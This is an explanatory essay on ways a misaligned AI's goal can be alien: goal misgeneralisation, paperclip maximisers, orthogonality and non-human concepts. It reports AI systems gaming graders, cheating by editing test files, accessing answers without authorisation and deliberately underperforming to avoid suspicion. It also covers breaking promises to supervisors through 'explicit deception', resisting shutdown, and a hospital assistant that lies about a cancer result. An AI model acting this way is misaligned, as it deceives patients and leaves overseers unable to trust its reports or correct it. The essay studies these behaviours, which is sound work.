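# Ways in which a misaligned AI goal can be alien to human intentions

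## What does it mean to call an AI's goal alien?

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A system that competently pursues something else is misaligned. Writers on the subject often describe such a system's goals as "alien", and the word also appears in titles such as *An Alien Mind*, an essay by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The word has several meanings. An alien goal may be one that no human has, one that no human could put into words, or one that mixes ordinary human values in bizarre proportions. Sometimes the word describes a system that has hardly any goal at all, only a collection of shifting drives.

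### How training leaves the goal open

Developers build a modern AI system as a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and set those values by training rather than writing a goal into the code. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the values to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. The reward depends on what the system did, regardless of why it did it.

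The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as a process of selection, in which patterns inside the network gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward. Quite different patterns can produce the same top-scoring behaviour. One might aim at the reward itself, and another at some distant outcome that the system can bring about only if it first gets through training intact. A third might be a patchwork of habits, each of which works in one part of training.

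An AI's intended goal is what its developers meant it to pursue, and its learned goal is what training made it pursue, so far as it pursues anything. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, mentions filing a tax return as a typical instrumental goal, since people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they really want. Claims that an AI's goal is alien are usually about its final goal. For example, an AI that stockpiled electricity to cure malaria would have a familiar final goal, even though its method was odd.

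*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the classic demonstration that a learned goal can differ from the intended one. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents became good at getting there. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

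The levels with moved coins were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the agent met in training. The agent kept its skills in these levels but did not pursue the intended goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. This differs from an ordinary breakdown, in which the agent would have got stuck or run into an enemy. The reward was not at fault, since the agent was rewarded only for getting coins. But "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves in every training level, so no amount of reward could favour one over the other.

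The agents might also have had a third goal, reaching the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent went through it all 114 times that it got that far, which supports "go right". But the part of the same network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for the coin far more often, but developers can only use this kind of remedy if they have noticed which two goals their training failed to separate.

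Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent that runs through a level will touch some coins by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.50%. In one recorded case, the agent jumped up and down endlessly against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it.

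Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the general form of the difficulty. Let U be the goal that the training reward expresses, let V be some other goal, and let S be the set of situations used in training. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if

best(U, s) = best(V, s) for every s in S,

where best(U, s) stands for all the ways of behaving that score highest by U in situation s. Suppose the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in S, and suppose U and V diverge sharply somewhere outside it. Then, they prove, the method may produce an agent that pursues V out there. Their example is an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from the verdicts of a human engineer. Even if every verdict in training is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say"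 fit the record equally well, and they part company on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorem establishes that the wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is. In practice, the design of the network, the learning algorithm and chance in the starting values make some goals more likely than others. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes, some of them for one object and then for another. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in combinations that training had never covered. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and a preference from the first stage of training tended to survive the second. The learned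 goals were therefore fairly orderly, even though the reward had not determined them outside the training mazes. Language models can also learn an unintended goal. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was in position A, and the model learned to choose that position.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal when an observer can view it as performing that task well. They add that this implies no "desire" on the system's part. A network can have a goal in this sense without having feelings or an internal representation of the goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, had the goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level.

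### Four versions of a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant on its wards. Its developers trained it to look after patients by reading their charts, answering their questions, passing on test results and booking follow-up appointments. The intended goal is for patients to be healthy and able to make their own decisions about their health, which requires that they know the truth. In training, staff and patients gave high scores to conversations that left patients informed, calm and on the right treatment. Hardly any of the test results in those conversations were grave.

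A patient asks an AI assistant whether her biopsy result has come back. It has, and it shows cancer, but the assistant tells her there is no news yet.

Why it does so depends on the learned goal, and two more terms help explain this. A concept is a category, such as "patient" or "in pain", that an agent uses to sort things. A weight is how much one value counts when it conflicts with another.

The assistant's goal may have foreign content, meaning that humans have the concepts to state the goal but do not want what it aims at for its own sake. For example, the assistant might pursue a low pulse reading on a patient's bedside monitor, which would rise if the patient learned they had cancer.

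An AI's goal may also rest on a non-human concept, a category the AI uses that matches no human category. For example, an AI medical assistant might try to keep patients in a condition that its network recognises reliably but that no language has a word for. Well-treated patients are nearly always in that condition, but a woman who has just heard that she has cancer is not.

An AI with strange weighting values things that humans value but trades them off at rates humans would reject. The assistant cares about the patient's peace of mind and her survival, as a good nurse would, but it would let her miss months of treatment to spare her one evening of worry.

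Finally, the assistant may have no single stable goal, only drives that vary by chance or context. If it got the same question and chart ten times, it might disclose the result six times and conceal it four times. Or it might conceal bad results from patients who ask by text message but disclose them to patients who ask aloud.

The patient hears the same sentence in every version, so she cannot tell from one evening's conversation which assistant she is dealing with. Finding out would take tests designed for that purpose.

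### Alien compared with what?

To call a goal "alien" is to compare it with something, and much of the confusion around the word comes from not saying what that something is. Writers use at least three reference points: what humans want, what humans can conceive, and what the system's developers intended.

Bostrom compares an AI's goals with what humans want. He writes that an AI can be "far less human-like in its motivations than a space alien". A creature from another planet would presumably have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury or its offspring. An AI need not care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to maximise the number of paperclips that will ever exist.

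In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judges motivations by what humans can conceive, and calls a motivation human-like if human-like concepts structure it. An AI that maximised paperclips, as a human understands paperclips, would therefore have a human-like motivation, even though no person has that goal. Bostrom classifies the same goal differently because he is answering a different question, not because he disagrees with Carlsmith about the AI.

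The developers' intention is a narrower standard, and an ordinary goal can fail it. Suppose that the hospital's income happened to rise and fall with the assistant's scores in training, and the assistant learned to pursue income. It conceals the biopsy result because the patient would otherwise transfer to a cancer centre across town and take her fees with her. The developers never intended this goal, but greed is a familiar human motive. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists goals that a fictional future system might pick up in training, including familiar ones such as power and resources, because they are useful in so many settings. A goal can also be strange even though it is exactly what the developer intended. Someone might build a program to calculate digits of pi for ever, but hardly anyone would want that for its own sake.

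| Goal | Do humans want it for its own sake? | Can humans conceive it? | Did the developers intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low pulse reading | No | Yes | No |
| A condition no language has a word for | No | No | No |
| Calm, at almost any cost to survival | Yes, but not at that rate | Yes | No |
| The hospital's income | Some do | Yes | No |
| Digits of pi, from a program built to produce them | Hardly anyone | Yes | Yes |

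The last column determines whether a system is misaligned. All misaligned assistants fail it, so the other two columns are more useful for telling them apart. An assistant with no stable goal has no row because there is no single goal to list in the first column. Definitions in the literature sometimes combine the standards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that the usual definitions of misalignment share the idea of goals or behaviours "unintended or undesirable from a human perspective", which covers both the developers' plans and everyone's wishes.

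The standards for calling a goal alien also vary. People want different things, although Bostrom argues that these differences look large only because people are used to comparing humans with one another. Among all possible minds, he says, Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are very similar. What humans can conceive changes over time. The introductory essay *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes someone from 500 years ago listening to a physics student reason about voltage and current. That person could not have conceived of a goal stated in those terms, but any electrician could explain it now.

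### Strange workings and harmful goals

An alien goal is also different from alien cognition, meaning inner workings unlike those of a human mind. Image classifiers, the programs that label photographs, evidently do not recognise cats the way people do, because small changes to a picture that would not trouble a person can make them mislabel it. Carlsmith points out that a classifier may still label cats reliably enough for practical use, including in pictures unlike those it trained on. He adds that human behaviour also comes from a tangle of circuits and rules of thumb, so the comparison should be between overall patterns of behaviour. By that standard, a hospital assistant with baffling internals could have exactly the goal its developers intended, while a short, readable program that only minimised a pulse reading would have an alien one.

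Evidence that an AI works in strange ways is easily mistaken for evidence that it has strange goals. Carlsmith wrote in late 2025 that the written reasoning of some models, in tests by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, gave him the impression of a "strange, alien mind". But he found that the goals misbehaving models had pursued up to then were mostly ones a human can readily understand, such as being helpful or getting the task done.

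Whether a goal is alien is also separate from whether it is harmful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that misalignment in the usual, weak sense is not enough to show that an AI would disempower humanity, and that this conclusion requires misalignment in a much stronger sense. Carlsmith similarly argues that a system with alien motives will behave oddly in some situations, but that these need not be the situations that matter, and that the odd behaviour need not be dangerous. The assistant that pursues a low pulse reading might treat patients with minor complaints for years and do them only good, while the one that pursues the hospital's income delays a cancer patient's treatment out of a familiar human motive.

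## Can an AI want something that no human wants?

A nurse would understand a hospital AI assistant that pursued low pulse readings, but she would not share its goal, because she cares about a pulse reading for what it reveals about the patient. Other goals with foreign content can also target something that people want only as a means.

The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is that as many paperclips as possible exist. An office manager wants paperclips only to hold papers together and stops ordering them when there are enough, but the maximiser has no reason to stop. In the usual story, it is extremely intelligent and makes itself more so to help it make paperclips. It eventually turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. It is a danger to people even though it bears them no ill will, because it can use their atoms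 to make paperclips.

Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on a website for alignment researchers, traces the idea to a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list. According to the entry, paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build a machine that maximizes them and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, they stir no emotions.

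Carlsmith calls a paperclip-maximising AI's motivation human-like only if the AI maximises paperclips "as a human would understand them". Yudkowsky's own version of the example may not meet that condition.

### From paperclips to squiggles

Many people took the paperclip maximiser to be a machine that someone, perhaps a factory owner, had told to make paperclips. On that reading, the AI pursues exactly the goal people gave it, and the lesson is that they should be careful what they ask for. Alignment researchers call this a failure of outer alignment. According to the Alignment Forum wiki, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant to illustrate a failure of inner alignment. In such a failure, people give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes produce one that looks arbitrary to them, perhaps because a mixture of drives collapses into a single simple goal. The wiki's editors have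 renamed its entry on the paperclip maximiser, and the AI it describes now fills the universe with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles".

An AI that wanted to make squiggles would have a goal that nobody ever asked for, even as a means to something else. Paperclips are different because a factory owner does want them, if only to sell them. On the popular reading of the paperclip example, the AI's goal exaggerates that request.

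A paperclip the size of a molecule cannot hold two sheets of paper together, so an AI that counts it as a success is not maximising paperclips as an office worker understands them. The AI's goal may still have foreign content if a chemist could write down which atoms make up these molecule-sized squiggles and how they join, because humans could then state the goal exactly, even if they found it pointless. But if only the AI could tell which molecules count, and every human description included some that the AI would reject, the goal would rest on a non-human concept. This might be a near-miss concept, which picks out the same objects as "paperclip" in any ordinary office.

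Foreign content can also be less arbitrary than this. The same wiki entry mentions an AI that tries to increase the number of smiles by rearranging people's faces or filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. People value smiles as a sign of happiness, but the AI's goal leaves out the happiness. The pulse reading is similar, as is the CoinRun agents' goal of reaching the right-hand end of a level, which nobody wants for its own sake.

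If a goal is just a pattern in competent behaviour, researchers have already trained systems with alien goals. But those systems could not reflect on what they were doing, and some philosophers doubt that a reflective agent could want just anything.

### Can anyone want a saucer of mud?

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but has no purpose for it and sees nothing good about it. She thought such a person was talking nonsense. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her requirement that a person "should see what he wants under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong that the thing has this good quality, but the quality must really be one of the many forms of good. A man who said that mud felt soothing on his hands would pass the test. If Anscombe is right, it seems nothing could want paperclips for their own sake,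 because it is hard to say what is good about adding one more paperclip to a heap of trillions.

Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, traces much of the appeal of Anscombe's argument to a point of grammar. "I want a fish" means one thing in a restaurant and another on a river bank with a rod in hand, and listeners use their knowledge of people to work out which is meant. That knowledge doesn't help them complete "I want a saucer of mud", so it sounds like nonsense. But if the speaker explains that he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, they know what he wants, which is how they can tell that he is weird. Lenman concludes that Anscombe confused two kinds of unintelligible desire: those where listeners cannot work out what the person is supposed to want, and those, like the desire for mud once explained, where they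 know what he wants but are baffled that anyone could want it.

The paperclip maximiser's goal is intelligible by this standard, because people can count the paperclips to tell whether the AI is achieving it.

Lenman also considers an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man who wants to turn on radios but does not care whether he hears anything. Quinn used him to attack the view that values come from desires, since the man has the urge but seems to see nothing worthwhile in turning on radios. Lenman replies that no desire, however ordinary, looks like a reason on its own. Someone who turns on the radio for the music also wants pleasure, does not want to look back on a joyless life, and would like other people to like him. Lenman argues that we come to talk of reasons because we have a large and stable pattern of such desires. He imagines a creature whose only desire is to go on eating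 plankton, and doubts that it would ever form the concept of a reason. The paperclip maximiser likewise has a single final goal, although it would also have many instrumental ones.

Anscombe's argument is about what counts as wanting. Even if she is right, a machine could steer the world towards more paperclips without, strictly speaking, wanting them.

### Indifference to Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether a clear preference could still be irrational. He imagined a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains as other people do, except those that fall on a Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. His preference contains no contradiction, but it seems irrational because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.

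Sharon Street defended this man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She holds that an agent's reasons depend on its own values, so someone with bizarre but fully consistent values, whom she calls an ideally coherent eccentric, need not be making any mistake. The 2009 blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* explains her argument and objects to it.

Street distinguishes two versions of the man. In one, his preferences change at midnight, and on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. His earlier and later selves conflict, almost as if a new person took over his body once a week. In the other, the man, whom Street calls Indy, remains indifferent throughout Tuesday. He feels the pain but stays calm, like a Buddhist monk who can distance himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy's planning seems less irrational once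 readers picture his life in detail.

The blog post's objection is that Indy hardly suffers on Tuesdays, so his preference may have nothing to do with the day itself. A hypothetical choice can test this. Indy can either suffer moderately on an actual Wednesday or have a machine make him fully experience intense suffering on a Tuesday, if necessary by making him think it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he accepts much worse suffering because of the name of a day and seems as irrational as ever.

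This makes it harder to see the preference as sane, but the last step still relies on the reader's intuition that Indy would be irrational, and Street holds that such intuitions do not bind a coherent agent who lacks them. However, the philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports a broad consensus that morality has certain objective features, which a theory of ethics ought to account for. It is not obvious how morality can have these features if, on Street's view, a sufficiently consistent eccentric is never mistaken.

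*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* applies Parfit's example to AI, arguing that a fully rational version of the man would come to care about all days equally, and that a vastly intelligent AI would likewise drop its arbitrary goals. But Parfit's man already cares about pain on the other six days, so his own values give him grounds to find the exception arbitrary. His case is closer to strange weighting, with a weight of zero on Tuesdays, than to foreign content. A paperclip maximiser does not care about pain on any day, and it has no wider concern that would make its interest in paperclips seem inconsistent.

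### Would a superintelligence give up its goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* defends it against the view that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would come to have moral goals.

Müller and Cannon give one argument for that view. They reason that an AI that surpassed people at every other kind of reasoning would presumably surpass them at moral reasoning too. Since people can ask whether their goals are sensible, so could the AI, and it would see that making paperclips forever is not worthwhile. Railton adds that learning to respond to moral considerations and to other features of the world may depend on each other, and cites evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, an AI would be unlikely to acquire either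 intelligence or morality without the other, though he does not claim that intelligence guarantees morality.

Dung replies that these arguments are about what an AI would understand, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about what it would want. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers without caring about their conclusions. It could reconsider its goal, but it would judge any change by the goal it already had. An AI that wanted paperclips would therefore have reason to keep wanting them, because it would make fewer if it stopped.

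People sometimes change their deepest aims, which looks like a counterexample. Dung suggests that basic drives may be the right comparison, since nobody reasons their way out of needing food or air. He also thinks training may set an AI's goals through a process separate from its reasoning, even if the two are closely connected in humans.

Häggström has made an argument from metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. It assumes that there are objective moral truths and that a superintelligence would know them. It also assumes internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted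 or leaned towards internalism. Far fewer may hold both views because, as Dung points out, believers in objective moral truth are more likely to reject internalism.

Dung grants the assumptions for the sake of argument, and asks what internalists make of amoralists, people who can discuss morality expertly but feel no pull to act on it. Internalists accept that such people exist, but deny that an amoralist who calls killing wrong is making a genuine moral judgement. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Like Anscombe's rule about the word "want", this restricts how people may describe the machine but doesn't affect what it does.

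Dung argues that to refute the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an AI needs particular final goals to gain certain abilities. Reinforcement learning suggests that it does not, because developers can train systems to excel at almost any scoring rule, including a faulty one that leads a game-playing agent to collect points by moving in circles. Dung assumes that the scoring rule determines the system's goal. The CoinRun agents are a counterexample, because they ran to the right although only coins earned reward. But they support his broader point that a system can be skilful without sharing the goal its developers wanted it to have. He leaves open whether developers could train the full range of a superintelligence's abilities with any scoring rule they liked.

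### What misbehaving models have pursued

The philosophical arguments therefore do not rule out goals that no human shares, but they do not show how often training produces them. The record of trained models is a better guide to that. Carlsmith judged in late 2025 that misbehaving models mostly had goals that people readily understand, such as being helpful. The misbehaviour included deceiving people, resisting shutdown and trying to escape their developers' control. He thought that some models might have come to value power or survival for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal, but he warned that this could change fast.

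People want most of these things too, so the evidence at the time did count against AIs having goals that no human shares. But a goal can be easy to understand without anyone sharing it, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Carlsmith himself mentions that an AI might care only about some alien version of reward, and researchers have since found much more evidence about models that pursue reward.

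*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models learn to pursue the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because satisfying the grader usually requires the same behaviour as doing what the developers intend.

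Occasionally, what a user asks for conflicts with what a grader rewards without anyone arranging it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number, and answered 4. But a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers would like, so the researchers needed to change what models believed without using the prompt.

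They did this by making two copies of a model and training both on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred explicit loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The documents described only what graders and users liked, never how AI systems behaved, so that the models had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

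gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f),

where f is a feature of the code, such as list comprehensions, and R is the share of a copy's answers that have it. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always followed users a gap of −100.

The method needs two parties with opposite preferences because models assume that people agree with one another. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

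To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right party for all three. It was less reliable on the other three sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

Højmark and colleagues then examined four stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those rivals against each other, how strongly the model favored one over the other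 changed comparatively little. The change was therefore specific to the grader and did not reflect a growing deference to authority in general.

They also tested honesty with an experiment in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to complete its task. A late-stage model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they implied that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early-stage model, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late-stage model's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the documents about rewarding honesty had the larger effect. In one case, the late-stage model described its own plan as "explicit deception" and went ahead with it.

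Training that rewards cheating has a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

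Most of these were short programming tasks, and the o3 results come from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model may seek reward in one setting but not in another. Still, other developers' models show related signs. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they steered the model against this representation, it behaved differently and earned less reward.

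Carlsmith observes that misbehaving models pursue goals people can understand. A model that tries to satisfy its grader fits this observation, but satisfying a grader is less clearly a human motive than being helpful or surviving.

### Is pleasing a grader a human motive?

Students often write what they think the examiner wants to read, so they might see nothing alien in the late o3 model. But a student usually wants good marks for the sake of something else, such as a university place or her parents' approval. If marks brought her none of these things, and did not even make her feel clever, she would probably lose interest in them.

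The model may want approval, which would be a familiar motive because people like others to think well of them even when they gain nothing from it. But the grader in a coding task may be just a program that runs tests and returns a score, with no opinion of the model. If the model's final goal is the score, that goal has foreign content, much like the low pulse reading. A model might also satisfy the grader to avoid being changed by training. The score would then be instrumental, and the model's final goal could be almost anything, including paperclips.

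Højmark and colleagues say that their measure does not distinguish between a model that wants reward as an end and one that wants it as a means. They include a transcript in which an o3 model puts graders ahead of users as its ultimate priority, but they chose it as a vivid example, and a model's account of its own priorities may be wrong. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on its current attempt at a task, but several similar motives are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. The experiments with invented documents show that beliefs about the grader drive the model's behaviour, which is compatible with more than one of these motives. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the model has an unintended motive, but much weaker evidence that it wants something foreign to humans.

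### The goblins

A goal like Yudkowsky's squiggles would have a much less obvious connection to training than reward does. One well-documented oddity in commercial language models looks at first like a small example of such a goal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. The company noticed an even bigger rise with GPT-5.4 and looked for the cause.

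OpenAI found that the mentions of goblins came mainly from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a setting users could choose. It produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy language. When staff compared different answers to the same problems, they found that in 76.2% of the datasets the reward tended to favour answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

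OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of goblins rose nearly as much, proportionally, when it was off. One likely reason is that developers reuse some of a model's answers as training material, so a habit in those answers can grow stronger and spread. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. When that model also mentioned goblins often, the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them.

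The origin of this habit resembles Yudkowsky's intended story. The developers rewarded playfulness, and the model learned something arbitrary that happened to go with it. But a habit of speech is not a goal, just as people who say "basically" in every other sentence do not have the goal of saying it. If the model had the goal of mentioning goblins, it might steer conversations towards folklore, or look for a way round the instruction in Codex. OpenAI reports no such behaviour. A metaphor needs some image, and a goblin is no harder for the model to use than another.

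Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that comes closer to having a goal of this kind. It exploits biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers in training, and conceals that this is its objective. The concealment is a means to an end, which the goblin habit did not involve. But the researchers gave the model this objective on purpose, to test methods of uncovering hidden goals, so it is not evidence that a model would acquire such an objective by accident.

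## Can a goal be built from concepts humans lack?

People can name paperclips, pulse readings and graders' scores, even though it would be odd to want them for their own sake. The hospital assistant's goal is to keep patients in a condition that no language has a word for, which is stranger because nobody could write that goal down. How much stranger it is depends on why no word for the condition exists.

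Humans may lack a concept for the patients' condition because nobody has needed one yet. If the assistant pointed out which patients were in the condition, nurses might learn to recognize it within a few months and give it a name. In that case, humans lacked the assistant's concept but could learn it, as they once learned the concept of voltage.

The concept might instead match a human concept in ordinary cases but not in others. People would already have a word that seemed to fit, such as "comfortable", and might use it for years without noticing that the assistant was tracking something else. Or the condition might depend on so many measurements, combined in such a complicated way, that humans could not understand it no matter how long they studied it.

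A near-miss can be easy or hard to learn, since the term describes only how a concept relates to a human one. Some take one sentence to explain.

### Honesty and schmonesty

Carlsmith imagines two AIs that behave honestly throughout training. One cares about honesty, while the other cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but diverges from it in certain other cases. The second AI isn't pretending during training, because what it wants to do there is also the honest thing to do.

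Carlsmith does not say where honesty and schmonesty diverge, but the hospital example can illustrate one possibility. Suppose the assistant counts a reply as schmonest if it matches the chart when the news is mild, or is soothing when the news is grave. Hardly any of the test results in training were grave, so almost every reply that earned a high score was both honest and schmonest. When the assistant tells the woman with cancer that there is no news yet, the reply is schmonest because it soothes her, even though it is a lie.

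The philosopher Nelson Goodman built the word "grue" in the same way. In Eklund's version, from *AI and Alien Languages*, something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and not observed before t. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", although the two claims imply different colors for emeralds that nobody sees until after t.

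Goodman argued that whether "green" or "grue" seems contrived depends on which concepts one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if someone observes the thing before t, and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if someone observes it before t, and bleen otherwise", and would think "green" was the contrived concept. In the same way, a network might represent schmonesty as a single category and need two clauses to define honesty.

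A network's goal depends heavily on the concepts it already has when its developers start to reward it. Carlsmith thinks this favours human concepts, because language models begin by learning to predict a vast amount of human writing and so need to understand words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness" very early. He contrasts this with evolution, which could not have made people care directly about passing on their genes, because until recently people had no such concept. He also notes that researchers who examine the insides of networks often find representations that humans recognise, but he warns that this evidence is subject to serious selection effects. Researchers are more likely to notice and report representations they recognise.

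Carlsmith accepts that knowing what honesty means does not make an AI care about it, but he argues that motives are more likely to form around concepts the AI has early on.

Concepts also differ slightly from person to person. Carlsmith describes Bob and Sally, who both care deeply about honesty and agree in nearly all everyday cases but would judge some far-fetched cases differently. "Honesty" therefore covers a cluster of similar human concepts, and schmonesty is non-human only if it falls outside that cluster. Even if it does, a schmonest AI would not necessarily be dangerous.

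### Electrons, effort and human values

Some alignment researchers believe the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds would settle on much the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. In a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this hypothesis. Yudkowsky had earlier called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and doubted that its thoughts would translate into human ones. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth argues, an AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever fitted its own concept of "human", and might replace people with something that also fitted but needed fewer resources. He gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of perhaps 10–20%.

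Yudkowsky is more measured in a comment under the post, where he says he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap between AI and human concepts about actions and what they make possible, and the least overlap on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works.

Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand". A proof can be easy for one mind and hard for another, so studying the proof alone will not reveal whether it is easy. An AI to which nothing feels like effort may have no such concept. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, or only by whether it can predict them at all. He adds that "easy to understand" may be general enough for the AI to have a counterpart after all.

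One reply lists "appealing" as another reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective. A commenter objects to the inclusion of "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that a couple had never married, while other people would say that they had, depending on how much weight each gives to religion and law. Many concepts that seem to describe the world may depend partly on who is using them.

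Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. Another commenter finds this plausible because people care about being happy or in pain and about having some control over their own futures, whereas a robot that only wanted to minimise the amount of blue in the universe would have to think about itself only if it was blue. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI would share human concepts of physics much more fully than the concepts needed to state what people want.

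The main reply is that human values are part of the world that an AI has to predict. An efficient way to predict people is to treat them as if they have goals, so an AI that deals with people should come to represent those goals. The commenter who makes this argument extends it, with less confidence, to what people would value if they thought more. For instance, someone watching a young cousin grow up can predict the cousin better with some idea of what the cousin will care about later.

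Someone objected that the values people profess are often not the ones they act on. The commenter answered that an AI would do well to represent both, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. In another reply, a participant expected that humans could learn what an extraterrestrial species finds easy to understand without using their own self-reflection.

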